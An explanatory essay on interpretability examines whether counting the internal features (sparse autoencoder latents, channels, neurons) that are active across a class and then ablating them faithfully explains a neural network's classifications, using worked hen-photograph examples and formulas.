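# Frequency-based feature selection and whether it explains a neural network's classifications faithfully

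## The question and the concepts it needs

Frequency-based feature selection is a method for explaining image classifiers and other neural networks that sort inputs into classes. An analyst finds the quantities inside the network that are active in most examples of a class, removes them, and checks whether the network stops assigning those examples to the class. The method belongs to interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

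Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "hen". An analyst runs many other hen photographs through the same network and lists the internal features that are active in most of them. Does the list explain why this photograph got the label? Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, examined a small case of this kind with CLIP, a network that labels an image by comparing it with short texts that name the candidate classes. They took two pictures of hens that differed in style and background. One internal feature, which they read as "hen", was active over the relevant part of both pictures. Others, which they read as "yellow" and "net", were active in only one. The shared feature may well have produced the label, and the yellow and the net may have had nothing to do with it. But the analyst knows only which features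 were active, and many features are active while a network labels a photograph.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The final layer gives every class a score, and the highest-scoring class is the label. A feature is any quantity inside the network that can be active or inactive on an input. The simplest is a neuron, a single number in one layer's list. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the image, the natural unit is a channel, the output of one detector at all positions. Properties of the image itself, such as the colour of a pixel or the presence of a beak, are input features. "Feature" on its own always means a quantity inside the network.

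Neurons are often poor entries for the analyst's list because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more input features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A network represents two properties, each either present (1) or absent (0), by storing the first minus the second as a single number. Reading a positive value as the first property and a negative value as the second fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each property appears independently in one image in a hundred, both appear together in one in ten thousand. Sharing a number therefore causes few errors when the properties are rare, but a neuron that holds this number doesn't represent either property alone.

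A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the basic version that Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe, an encoder turns the layer's activation vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

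$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activation in $z$, so that most entries end up at zero on any given input. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, with its own direction in the dictionary and its own activation on every input. Lim and colleagues' dictionary had 49,152 latents for a layer only 768 numbers wide.

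An SAE reconstructs the network's activations imperfectly, so when an analyst edits latents, the fair comparison is with the network running on the SAE's unedited output (the reconstruction baseline), not with the original network. A deeper worry is that quite different sparse dictionaries can reach similar values of the loss, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. So although a latent is a good guess at a part of the network, that guess needs testing.

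The class frequency of a feature is the share of a class's examples on which its activation exceeds a stated threshold. If the "hen" feature is above the threshold on 45 of 50 hen photographs, its class frequency for hens is 90%. A feature with a high class frequency is class-common, regardless of how often it is also active on other classes, such as ducks.

### Ablation, attribution and faithfulness

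Ablating one or more features means replacing their activations with zero, an average or values from another input, then running the rest of the network to see how the output changes.

An attribution method gives each item a score for its contribution to one output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the items can be input features, training examples or internal components, and that the same few techniques recur for all three. Some methods remove items and observe how the output changes, sometimes averaging over many combinations of removals. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, or fit a simple linear model near the case being explained. Unlike a frequency count, an attribution score refers to the output. An analyst can compute the class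 frequency of every latent from photographs that people have sorted into classes, without looking at the labels the network gave.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computes to reach its output, and plausible if it convinces people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should distinguish the two, using the example of an invented system that highlights words in a text. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task with these highlights, because the sensible-looking ones appear with correct answers, but the highlighted words have no connection with how the model reached any answer.

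The hen list has the same problem. "Comb, beak, feathers" would convince anyone who knows what a hen looks like, but only because it matches what they already know. The list doesn't show whether the network uses those features or relies on something else, such as chicken wire.

Nobody can check a list of features directly against the network's reasoning, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because these proxies rest on different assumptions and their results can vary between tasks and models. Researchers also disagree about how much faithfulness should require. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory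 faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the network's internal mechanism. The first doesn't guarantee the second, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs.

Even the behavioural standard requires more than a list of features. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, measure faithfulness with a surrogate, a simple rule that computes the network's output from the explanation alone. The smaller the gap between the rule's outputs and the network's, across all classes, the more faithful the explanation. A list of hen features includes no such rule, so it doesn't specify how much each feature counts, how the features combine, or what would have changed the label to "duck". Shi and colleagues set a stricter standard for the strongest of their six levels of claim about a feature, requiring the account to predict the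 results of interventions that were not used to build it.

No short explanation will fully meet these standards, because it leaves out most of what the network does. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across tasks and regions of inputs. That seems the only workable way to ask whether the hen list is faithful.

### Five claims about one feature

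The phrase "the features behind the hen label" can mean at least five things, which are easy to confuse.

| Claim about a latent | What it amounts to |
|---|---|
| It is common | It is active in most hen images |
| It is specific | It is active more often, or more strongly, in hen images than in images of other classes |
| It is necessary | Hen images lose the label when the analyst ablates it |
| It is sufficient | Hen images keep the label when it is the only feature left in place |
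| It took part | On this photograph, its activation contributed to the label |

A latent for feathers might be common in hen images, active in nearly every one, but not specific to them, because ducks and ostriches have feathers too. A latent for chicken wire could be specific but uncommon, active in one hen image in ten and almost nowhere else. Both claims describe only correlations between latents and classes.

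Necessity and sufficiency concern what happens when someone intervenes on the network. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use logic gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching* to explain why neither implies the other. Suppose the network returns "hen" only if a comb latent and a beak latent are both active. Ablating either one removes the label, so each is necessary, but neither is sufficient. Now suppose instead that either latent is sufficient. On a photograph that shows both comb and beak, ablating just one changes nothing, so an analyst who only ablated latents one at a time would miss both.

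A positive ablation result also has limits. It holds for the inputs tested, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that on other inputs a different feature might compensate for the missing one. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that a component's necessity does not identify what information it carries. For example, a latent that merely keeps the layer's activations in the range that later layers can handle would be necessary for every hen image, but also for every teapot image.

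The analyst's original claim, that a feature took part in the decision, is about a single photograph. *VisionLogic* (2025), which explains vision models through features with a separate threshold for each class, separates this claim from commonness by counting both how often a feature is active and how often the method selects it as relevant to the decision. Joshi and colleagues make the distinction more generally, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers associations, such as commonness and specificity. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as the average result of an ablation over a set of hen images. The top rung covers counterfactuals about one particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

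Unlike a patient in a drug trial, a network can be run again on the same photograph with the latent ablated, so the analyst can check whether the label changes. This narrows the gap, although Joshi and colleagues insist that a counterfactual also has to specify what stays fixed. But even a clear result doesn't fully settle whether the latent took part in the classification. In the network where either a comb or a beak is enough for the label "hen", both latents may raise the "hen" score on a photograph that shows both features, so both take part even though removing one doesn't change the label.

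### Necessity and sufficiency as rates

For a class $c$ and a set of features $S$ in one layer, let $E_c$ be the examples of the class that the intact network labels correctly. Write $\hat{y}_{-S}(x)$ for the label of example $x$ after ablation of $S$, and $\hat{y}_{S}(x)$ for its label after ablation of every other feature in the layer. The necessity rate and the sufficiency rate are

$$NR(S,c) = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{x \in E_c} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{-S}(x) \neq c], \qquad SR(S,c) = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{x \in E_c} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_{S}(x) = c]$$

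where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the features are SAE latents, "intact" means the reconstruction baseline.

Suppose the network labels 40 of 50 hen photographs correctly. With $S$ ablated, 30 of the 40 lose the label, so the necessity rate is 75%. With only $S$ in place, 24 of the 40 keep it, so the sufficiency rate is 60%. Given only these rates, the number of photographs that pass both tests could be anywhere from 14 to 24. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) therefore also reports the share of examples that pass both. The formulas for the two rates here are modeled on that paper's, which are for networks that answer questions about images.

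As another precaution, they discard any example that the network still answers correctly when a plain grey picture replaces the real one. This matters for classifiers too. If a layer's features carry everything it passes on, setting them all to zero gives later layers the same input for every photograph, so the network always returns the same label. If that label is "hen", the empty set of features has a sufficiency rate of 100% for hens.

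The size of $S$ also matters. Ablating enough features will change the network's predictions for nearly any class, so a necessity rate means little without a matched control, in which the analyst ablates the same number of other features with similar frequency and strength.

Both rates also leave out the photographs that the network misclassifies. Jacovi and Goldberg would object, since they want tests of faithfulness that do not depend on correct labels. A wrong classification needs explaining as much as a correct one does. *VisionLogic* avoids part of the problem by grouping images by the label the network gave them, so a photograph of a hen that the network labels a duck is grouped with the ducks.

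### The proposal at its strongest

The proposal is to select features by class frequency, keep those with a high necessity rate, and offer them as the explanation of the label. Each step makes up for a weakness in the other. Counting removes features that are accidental to single photographs, like the yellow and the net in Lim and colleagues' example. Ablation removes features that are active on every hen but have no effect on any later layer.

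It also takes little compute. Testing 49,152 latents one at a time would take 49,152 extra runs of the network for every image, whereas counting takes one run per image for all the latents together, and ablating the shortlist as a set takes one more. Anyone with the same network, images, threshold and replacement values can repeat the procedure and should get the same numbers. Nobody has to judge whether the features look right for a hen, which is the kind of judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep out of tests of faithfulness.

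A more ambitious version of the idea appears in formal verification, which proves properties of programs. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) pairs a set of active neurons with a set of inactive ones and treats the pattern, where a suitable one exists, as a certificate for a class, meaning that every input that fits the pattern provably gets the label. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the "essential neurons" in such patterns and recommends identifying them first and verifying afterwards. Counting followed by ablation uses the same order but replaces the proof with an experiment, which makes it practical where a proof is infeasible.

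A defender of the proposal can then argue that the network uses the surviving features to recognise hens, because they are active on most hen images and the network no longer labels those images "hen" without them. On this view, features linked to the label only by coincidence would have failed one of these two tests. Since the surviving features are also active on this photograph, the defender can conclude that they are why it got the label.

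## How features are selected by counting

The defender's argument starts from a finished list of class-common features. Making that list takes several decisions, and two analysts who decide differently can get different features for the same class in the same network.

### The procedure in PatchSAE

Lim and colleagues compared the two hens using PatchSAE, a sparse autoencoder they trained on the image half of CLIP. This half is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and passes one vector per patch through its layers. The version they used, ViT-B/16, has 12 layers and 14 × 14 = 196 patches, plus one extra vector for the whole image. PatchSAE rewrites the vectors that leave layer 11, the second to last. On average, about 149 of its 49,152 latents are active per vector.

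To find the latents typical of a class, Lim and colleagues start from single patches. Write $h_{i,j}[s]$ for the activation of latent $s$ on patch $j$ of image $i$. The latent counts as active on that patch if its activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which they set to 0.2. They count the active patches in each image, then add up these counts over $I_c$, the training images that people have labelled as class $c$:

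$$a_{i,j}[s] = \mathbf{1}[h_{i,j}[s] > \tau], \qquad a_i[s] = \sum_{j} a_{i,j}[s], \qquad a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in I_c} a_i[s]$$

Finally, the method ranks the latents by $a_c[s]$ and keeps the top $k$. Summing over images of every class gives a dataset-level count $a_D[s]$. How far an activation exceeds the threshold does not affect these counts, so an activation of 0.21 counts as much as one of 5.

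### Patches or images

The quantity $a_c[s]$ is a number of patches, so it isn't the class frequency defined earlier, which is a share of images. The two are related by

$$a_c[s] = |I_c| \cdot f_c[s] \cdot \bar{n}_c[s]$$

where $f_c[s]$ is the share of the class's images with at least one active patch and $\bar{n}_c[s]$ is the average number of active patches in those images. A latent can therefore rank high because it appears in many images or because it covers a lot of each image it appears in.

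Take 50 hen photographs. A "beak" latent is active in 48 of them, on 4 patches each, for a total of 192. A "grass" latent is active in only 20, but on 120 patches each, for a total of 2,400. Grass outranks beak by more than twelve to one, although most of the photographs have no grass in them. An analyst who wants features common to the class would do better to count images:

$$f_c[s] = \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{i \in I_c} \mathbf{1}[a_i[s] \geq m]$$

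With $m = 1$, a single active patch is enough. Beak now scores 96% and grass 40%.

Lim and colleagues select latents for a class by counting patches, but they also compute every latent's "activated frequency", the share of all images on which it has a positive activation. Counts over text can likewise be made per document or per token (a word or piece of a word). Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, treat a latent as active on a news article if it is active on at least one token. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, count tokens instead, in models that answer questions about pictures.

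Counting images has its own weakness, which is sensitivity to noise. Suppose a latent fires by accident on 1% of patches, independently. The chance that it fires somewhere in a picture of 196 patches is $1 - 0.99^{196}$, or about 86%, so it would seem common in pictures of hens even if it had no connection to them. Raising $m$ to 3 or 4 patches removes most such accidents but may also remove small features, such as an eye.

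Other methods rank latents by strength. *SALVE* (2025) averages each latent's activation over the images of a class and ranks latents by that average, so a latent must be both frequent and strong to score well. This may often produce a list similar to the one from counting. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a strong positive correlation between how often a latent is active and how strongly, in SAEs for three vision transformers, including CLIP. But that correlation is across whole dictionaries and all images, so it doesn't guarantee that both methods would select the same top ten latents for hens.

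### Earlier methods for channels and neurons

Researchers counted active features across a class before they had SAEs for image models. Summit, a visualisation tool by Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), does this for the channels of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, Summit keeps only each channel's maximum activation over all positions, so a channel that responds strongly to one small beak scores as high as one that responds equally strongly across the whole image.

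Hohman and colleagues describe two ways to turn these maxima into a count. One marks a fixed number of top channels in each image and counts how many of the class's images each channel is marked in. They object to their own rule because the right number of channels varies from image to image. If one channel dominates an image, the rule still marks several others, and if many channels are about equally active, it leaves most of them out.

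Their preferred rule scales the maxima in a layer to sum to 1, then marks channels as active from the strongest down until their shares total 3%. In a layer of 500 equally active channels, each has a share of 0.2%, so the rule marks 15. If the strongest channel has 2% and the next has 1%, it marks only those two. Under both rules, whether a channel counts as active depends on the other channels in the same image, whereas PatchSAE compares every latent with the same fixed threshold.

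Summit's best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. One of the channels that stand out for this class responds to hands holding a fish, presumably because anglers took many of the photographs. Hohman and colleagues write that the network's prediction depends on this channel. Their counts show that it is common in tench images, and they also estimate how strongly channels feed into one another between layers, but neither method involves ablating the channel.

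The maximum is only one way to reduce a channel to a single number. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) compares it with the average, the square root of the summed squares, and the sum of all values above a cut-off. It uses the last as its default because that gave the clearest class-by-class stripes in its heatmaps. This sum grows with the active area, as PatchSAE's patch count does. Choosing the summary that separates classes best also builds some class specificity into the selection before any counting starts.

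A different line of work aimed to catch adversarial images, pictures that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, trace an "effective path" through the network for each image. They begin at the output neuron $p$ of the predicted class, whose value $n_p$ is a sum of contributions, each the value $n_k$ of a neuron in the layer before times a weight $w_{k,p}$. They keep the smallest set $K$ of those neurons for which

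$$\sum_{k \in K} n_k\, w_{k,p} \geq \theta\, n_p$$

and then repeat the step for every neuron they kept, back to the first layer. In a small example from Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Ptolemy*, a later system of the same kind, the output neuron has the value 0.46 and $\theta$ is 0.6, so the kept contributions must reach 0.276. The two largest add up to 0.3, and the other neurons drop out.

A class path is the union of the effective paths of all training images that the network correctly labels as that class. Unlike a PatchSAE count, an effective path includes neurons based on their estimated contribution to the output, so a very active neuron with a small weight is left out. Gan and colleagues also offer a faster variant that works forwards through the network and, like Summit, selects by activity, taking the neurons with the largest values in each layer.

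Qiu and colleagues measured the overlap of two class paths by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. In LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the average overlap was about 0.5. If two paths are equally large, this means that they share two thirds of their connections, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as half common and half distinctive. The path for the digit 1 overlapped least with the others, at about 0.35. Gan and colleagues found an average overlap of 36% for ten random ImageNet classes in the network AlexNet, and 61% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, in a different network. They attribute the difference to the classes, since CIFAR-10 has similar ones such as cats and dogs, so how distinctive a class's features look depends on which other classes are in the comparison.

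### Union, intersection and what lies between

A union keeps every feature that was important in at least one image, meaning its class frequency is above zero. It would include both the yellow and the net from the hen photographs. An intersection keeps only features active in every image, which have a frequency of 100%. Cut-offs between these two frequencies give selections between the union and the intersection.

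The union and the intersection both depend on the number of images. A latent that is active on 1% of hen photographs has a 63% chance of being included in a union over 100 of them. A latent that is active on 95% has only about an 8% chance of remaining in an intersection over 50. With more images, unions grow and intersections shrink, whereas an estimate of class frequency becomes more precise. The growth of unions may be modest in practice. Gan and colleagues observed that their class paths begin to level off at around 100 images, partly because fewer than 5% of neurons are usually important for any one input.

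Another problem with the intersection is that it keeps every feature that is active on all inputs, although it excludes accidental ones. In language models, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses as its baseline the neurons that are active throughout every sentence of a given language. This rule selects a relatively large set for each language, and the sets overlap.

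### Threshold, list length, layer and grouping

When all latents share one threshold, a latent's class frequency depends on the scale of its activations. A latent with an activation of 0.1 on every hen patch has a class frequency of 0% at PatchSAE's threshold of 0.2 and 100% at a threshold of 0.05. Some SAEs avoid a numerical threshold by keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Kerrigan and colleagues' SAE keeps 8 of 6,144 latents on each token. Whether a latent is active then depends on the other latents' activations, and the designer chooses how many to keep when training the SAE instead of choosing a threshold when counting.

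A top-$k$ rule always returns $k$ latents, so the choice of $k$ matters. If only four latents are consistently active on hens and $k$ is 10, the rule fills the list with the next six in the ranking, perhaps latents for grass and sky. Hohman and colleagues' objection to selecting a fixed number of channels per image therefore also applies to selecting a fixed number of latents per class. A minimum class frequency avoids this padding but gives lists of different lengths, which makes ablation results harder to compare between classes.

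The choice of layer changes what kinds of features can be on the list. Lim and colleagues trained separate SAEs on layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 and examined the latents that activated most strongly on a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. These corresponded to the bridge itself in layer 11 and to a triangular shape in layers 5 and 8, but the researchers could not easily interpret those in layer 2. Classes also differ within a layer. In one late layer of InceptionV1, Summit shows a few dominant channels for strawberries but many weaker ones for drums, so a short list would cover strawberries much better than drums.

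PatchSAE groups images by their true label, so a class's count can include images to which the network gives another label. In Lim and colleagues' set-up, CLIP labels about 68% of ImageNet images correctly, so it probably misclassifies roughly a third of the images behind an average class's count. Lim and colleagues also tested CLIP on photographs of aircraft, and for one half of the classes it labelled only about 22% correctly. A feature list for one of those classes mostly describes images that CLIP assigns to other classes. The list may accurately describe what is active when CLIP sees that aircraft, but it is a poor guide to why CLIP uses the label.

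Zhao and colleagues count only examples that the network classifies correctly, which they say reduces noise from failures. The two groups who built class paths also count only correct examples. *VisionLogic* groups examples by predicted label, which keeps the errors. This seems the better default for explaining the labels the network assigns.

Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, lets the user set both labels, for example articles about science that the model takes for business news. It then ranks latents by the share of their activating articles that fall into the chosen group. This reverses class frequency. Class frequency asks how many hen images activate the latent, and SAEfarer's measure asks how many of the images that activate the latent are hens. Bayes' rule connects them:

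$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(s)}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show hens. A "wire" latent is active on 5 of the hen photographs and no others, so its class frequency is 10% but its score in SAEfarer would be 100%. A "feathers" latent is active on 48 of the hen photographs and 352 photographs of other birds, so its class frequency is 96% and its score would be 12%.

### Features common to every class

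A latent that responds to edges or ordinary daylight may be active on nearly every image of a hen or a teapot, so counting alone would put it at the top of the list for both classes.

Counting selects shared features more often in some cases than in others. Lee and Har (2026), in *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers*, counted latents in a small vision transformer that sorts pictures into 100 classes. The most frequent latents for single classes had an overlap of only 0.16 with the most frequent latents overall. The overlap between bowls and plates was about 0.38, while unrelated classes hardly overlapped. But Lee and Har's sparse autoencoder covers only the whole-image vector in the last layer, where class information is probably concentrated. Counts over patches or earlier layers could well find more shared features.

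*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) gives a clear example of the problem in a text-retrieval model. For a passage about living costs in the 1960s, broad latents, such as one for definitions and distinctions in text, dominated the ranking. After a correction that gives less weight to latents active in many documents, a latent for financial benchmarks around 1960 rose to the top.

The simplest correction compares a feature's frequency in the class with its frequency elsewhere. Lim and colleagues select the top latents of the whole dataset separately and use them as a control in their ablation experiments. Zhao and colleagues, whose groups are cultures, include the comparison in the score itself. One score is the distance between a neuron's frequency in one group and its average frequency across all groups. Another is the gap between the neuron's highest and second-highest group frequencies.

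Entropy measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over classes. Lim and colleagues take the images that activate a latent most strongly, compute the share $p_c$ of the latent's total activation that falls on each class, and calculate

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The label entropy of the images that activate a latent most strongly is zero if they all have the same label, and it grows as more classes contribute. Since it uses only these images, a latent that is weakly active on everything and strongly active on hens can still have low entropy. Lim and colleagues add a second statistic, the standard deviation of the label numbers, because ImageNet's numbering places related classes near each other. A latent for dogs would have high entropy, since there are many breeds, but a low standard deviation. A latent for the colour blue would be high on both.

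*Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) uses entropy to select neurons in language models. For each neuron, it computes the share of tokens in each language on which the neuron is active, rescales the shares to sum to 1, and selects the neuron if their entropy is low. It also requires a minimum frequency, because a neuron that is active on very few tokens, all of them French, would otherwise look perfectly specific to French. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough.

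The remaining correction comes from text search, where a word that appears in most documents says little about any one of them. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, collect a cluster of high-scoring neurons for each of many questions. They multiply each neuron's score by its inverse cluster attribution,

$$\mathrm{ica}(n) = \log \frac{|C|}{|\{c \in C : n \in c\}| + 1}$$

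where $C$ is the set of clusters. The factor shrinks to about zero for a neuron in every cluster. They also delete outright any neuron that appears in more than a set percentage of clusters. The scores are attributions, but the same weighting works for counts if each class's list takes the place of a cluster.

An invented example with 100 classes shows how the corrections differ. The "edges" latent is active on 98% of images in every class, "feathers" on 96% of hen images and 95% of duck images, "comb" on 90% of hen images, and "wire" on 10% of hen images. The last three are not active on any other class. For the last column, a class's list contains every latent that is active on more than 50% of its images.

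| Latent | Frequency in hens | Distance from average | Margin over runner-up | Entropy of frequencies | Frequency × inverse weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.61 | −0.01 |
| Feathers | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 3.37 |
| Comb | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 3.52 |
| Wire | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | not on a list |

Every correction removes edges, but the corrections disagree about feathers. Feathers rank first by distance from the average but second to last by margin, because of a single similar class. Entropy gives the rare wire latent the same rank as the comb.

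Stricter corrections have done better in tests. Zhao and colleagues found that their margin score was better than raw frequency or entropy at picking out neurons whose ablation hurt answers about one culture in particular. Chen and colleagues changed the values of the selected neurons and divided the average effect on related questions by the effect on unrelated ones. When they suppressed neurons chosen for questions in particular languages, this ratio was 2.2 with attribution scores alone, 8.5 with inverse weighting, and 36.0 when they also deleted the common neurons.

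But a ratio of that kind favors specific neurons almost by construction, since neurons that matter for all questions increase the denominator, and it doesn't show that the deleted neurons were unimportant. Chen and colleagues' questions were multiple-choice, and some of the common neurons expressed the option letters "A" and "B", which the model quite possibly needs for every answer. Lim and colleagues regard a very frequent latent as either a common concept or noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that language-model latents active on more than 10% of tokens are features rather than noise.

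Whether to correct for shared features therefore depends on what the analyst wants to explain. To explain why the network chose "hen" over "duck", an analyst can reasonably drop the features that the two classes share. But a list meant to describe how the network gets from a photograph to "hen" can't leave out features just because photographs of teapots also activate them.

### Frequency in the data and frequency in the network

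All these counts concern activations inside a network. Input features can also be counted, but the result means something else. In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Each node has input features, such as the words in the paper. As a baseline for their own attribution method, they rank the input features by their average value in each class. For words marked present or absent, this average is the word's frequency in the class.

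That ranking depends only on the training data, so it would be the same for a well-trained network, a badly trained one or no network at all. Sahoo and Mishra note that a network must have learned the correlations in the data for the frequent features to be the ones it relies on.

Activation frequency depends on both the network and the data. Suppose 10% of the hen photographs show chicken wire. A network with no feature for wire has no wire activations to count, but if a network has a latent that reliably detects wire, the count is 10% whether the later layers treat wire as evidence for a hen or ignore it.

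## How a feature's frequency relates to its causal effect

Whether later layers use the wire latent depends on its gradient, which measures how sensitive the class score is to the latent's activation. Multiplying activations by gradients estimates the effect of ablation and shows how much of that estimate comes from frequency.

### From frequency to average effect

Let $M(x)$ be the network's score for "hen" on photograph $x$, or the margin by which "hen" leads the next class. Let $z(x)$ be a latent's activation and $g(x) = \partial M / \partial z$ its gradient, both from an ordinary run of the network. Zero ablation changes the activation by $-z$. To first order, meaning that the gradient stays the same all the way down to zero, the score changes by

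$$M(x)\big|_{z=0} - M(x) \approx -z(x)\,g(x)$$

If a comb latent has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 1.5, ablating it should lower the hen score by about 3. The product $z\,g$ is the latent's contribution on that photograph. If the latent is active on several patches, its contribution is the sum of the products over those patches. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived this estimate to choose which channels to delete to make a network faster. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) gives the same derivation for SAE latents in language models.

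Photographs on which the latent is inactive add nothing to the class average, because $z$ is zero. The average contribution is therefore

$$\frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{x \in I_c} z(x)\,g(x) = f_c \cdot \bar{k}_c$$

where $f_c$ is the latent's class frequency and $\bar{k}_c$ is its mean contribution on the photographs where it is active. A latent that is active on 90% of hens and contributes 0.1 each time has an average contribution of 0.09. One that is active on 30% and contributes 2 has an average of 0.6. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, split the same average differently, into a product of means plus a covariance, which can dominate when a latent is rarely active.

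The formula is exact if any activation above zero counts as active. With a higher threshold, such as PatchSAE's 0.2, the count leaves out weak activations that still contribute, though probably not much. Kerrigan and colleagues note that a latent's low activations tend to be noisier and less important than its high ones.

The replacement value matters more. If the analyst replaces the activation with an average $r$ instead of zero, the estimated change is $(r - z)\,g$. Photographs without the feature then contribute to the estimated effect too, because ablation switches the feature on in them. A latent with the same activation on every image has $r = z$, so replacing it with its average has no effect, even if the score is very sensitive to it.

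For zero ablation, suppose latent A is more frequent than latent B and both raise the score. B still has the larger average effect if

$$\frac{\bar{k}_B}{\bar{k}_A} > \frac{f_A}{f_B}$$

Among latents with class frequencies between 80% and 100%, the right-hand side is at most 1.25. If one of these latents contributes over 25% more when active than another, it will therefore outrank it, whatever their exact frequencies. But a latent active on 1% of hens would need a contribution 90 times as large to match one active on 90%. Frequency is therefore much more useful for excluding rare latents than for ranking common ones.

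Frequency also doesn't show whether a latent raises or lowers a class's score. A latent can be active on most hens and lower the hen score, so that ablating it strengthens the hen classification. Guo and colleagues give an example from a language model completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents with a method that detects dependence between activations and the model's output. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed that probability, although it changed the layer's activations four times as much.

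If a latent raises the score on some photographs and lowers it on others, its average contribution may be close to zero even though it affects the score on every one. Molchanov and colleagues avoid this cancellation by averaging absolute values. When they deleted channels in order of measured effect, starting with the smallest, the network stayed more accurate if they ranked the channels by absolute effect rather than signed effect. The formula above still holds with absolute contributions in place of signed ones.

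### How accurate the estimate is

The estimate assumes a constant gradient, which is only approximately true in a real network. Guo and colleagues compared the estimate with actual ablations of single latents in four language models. It correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. They also shifted activations along the latents' directions. When the shifts were scaled to each latent's maximum observed activation, the estimate had the right sign for nearly all latents, but at five times that size it was very inaccurate for most.

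Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error. For zero ablation of one latent, its largest part is usually

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,z^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial z^2}$$

If the comb latent again has $z = 2$ and $g = 1.5$, and the second derivative is −1, the first-order estimate is −3 and the correction is −2, so the hen score actually falls by about 5. Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the correction to the estimate, here two thirds, as a warning sign. When this ratio is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

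The curvature comes mainly from the layers after the ablated component. Across three families of language models, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature from these later layers was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. An analyst therefore can't judge the estimate by inspecting the feature alone.

Some errors hide important components altogether, and *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of this in language models. The first is saturated attention. A transformer uses attention to move information between positions, and when attention already puts nearly all its weight on one position, small changes have almost no effect even if a large change would have a big one. The second is cancellation between positive and negative effects.

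### When the rankings agree

Ranking features by frequency gives the same order as ranking them by average effect if their contributions when active are about equal, or if more frequent features also contribute more when active. Contributions could plausibly be about equal in a network's final layer. Each class score there is a weighted sum of features, so the gradient of the score with respect to a feature is a fixed weight. If the features for a class have similar weights and similar strengths when active, their average effects differ mainly because some are active more often.

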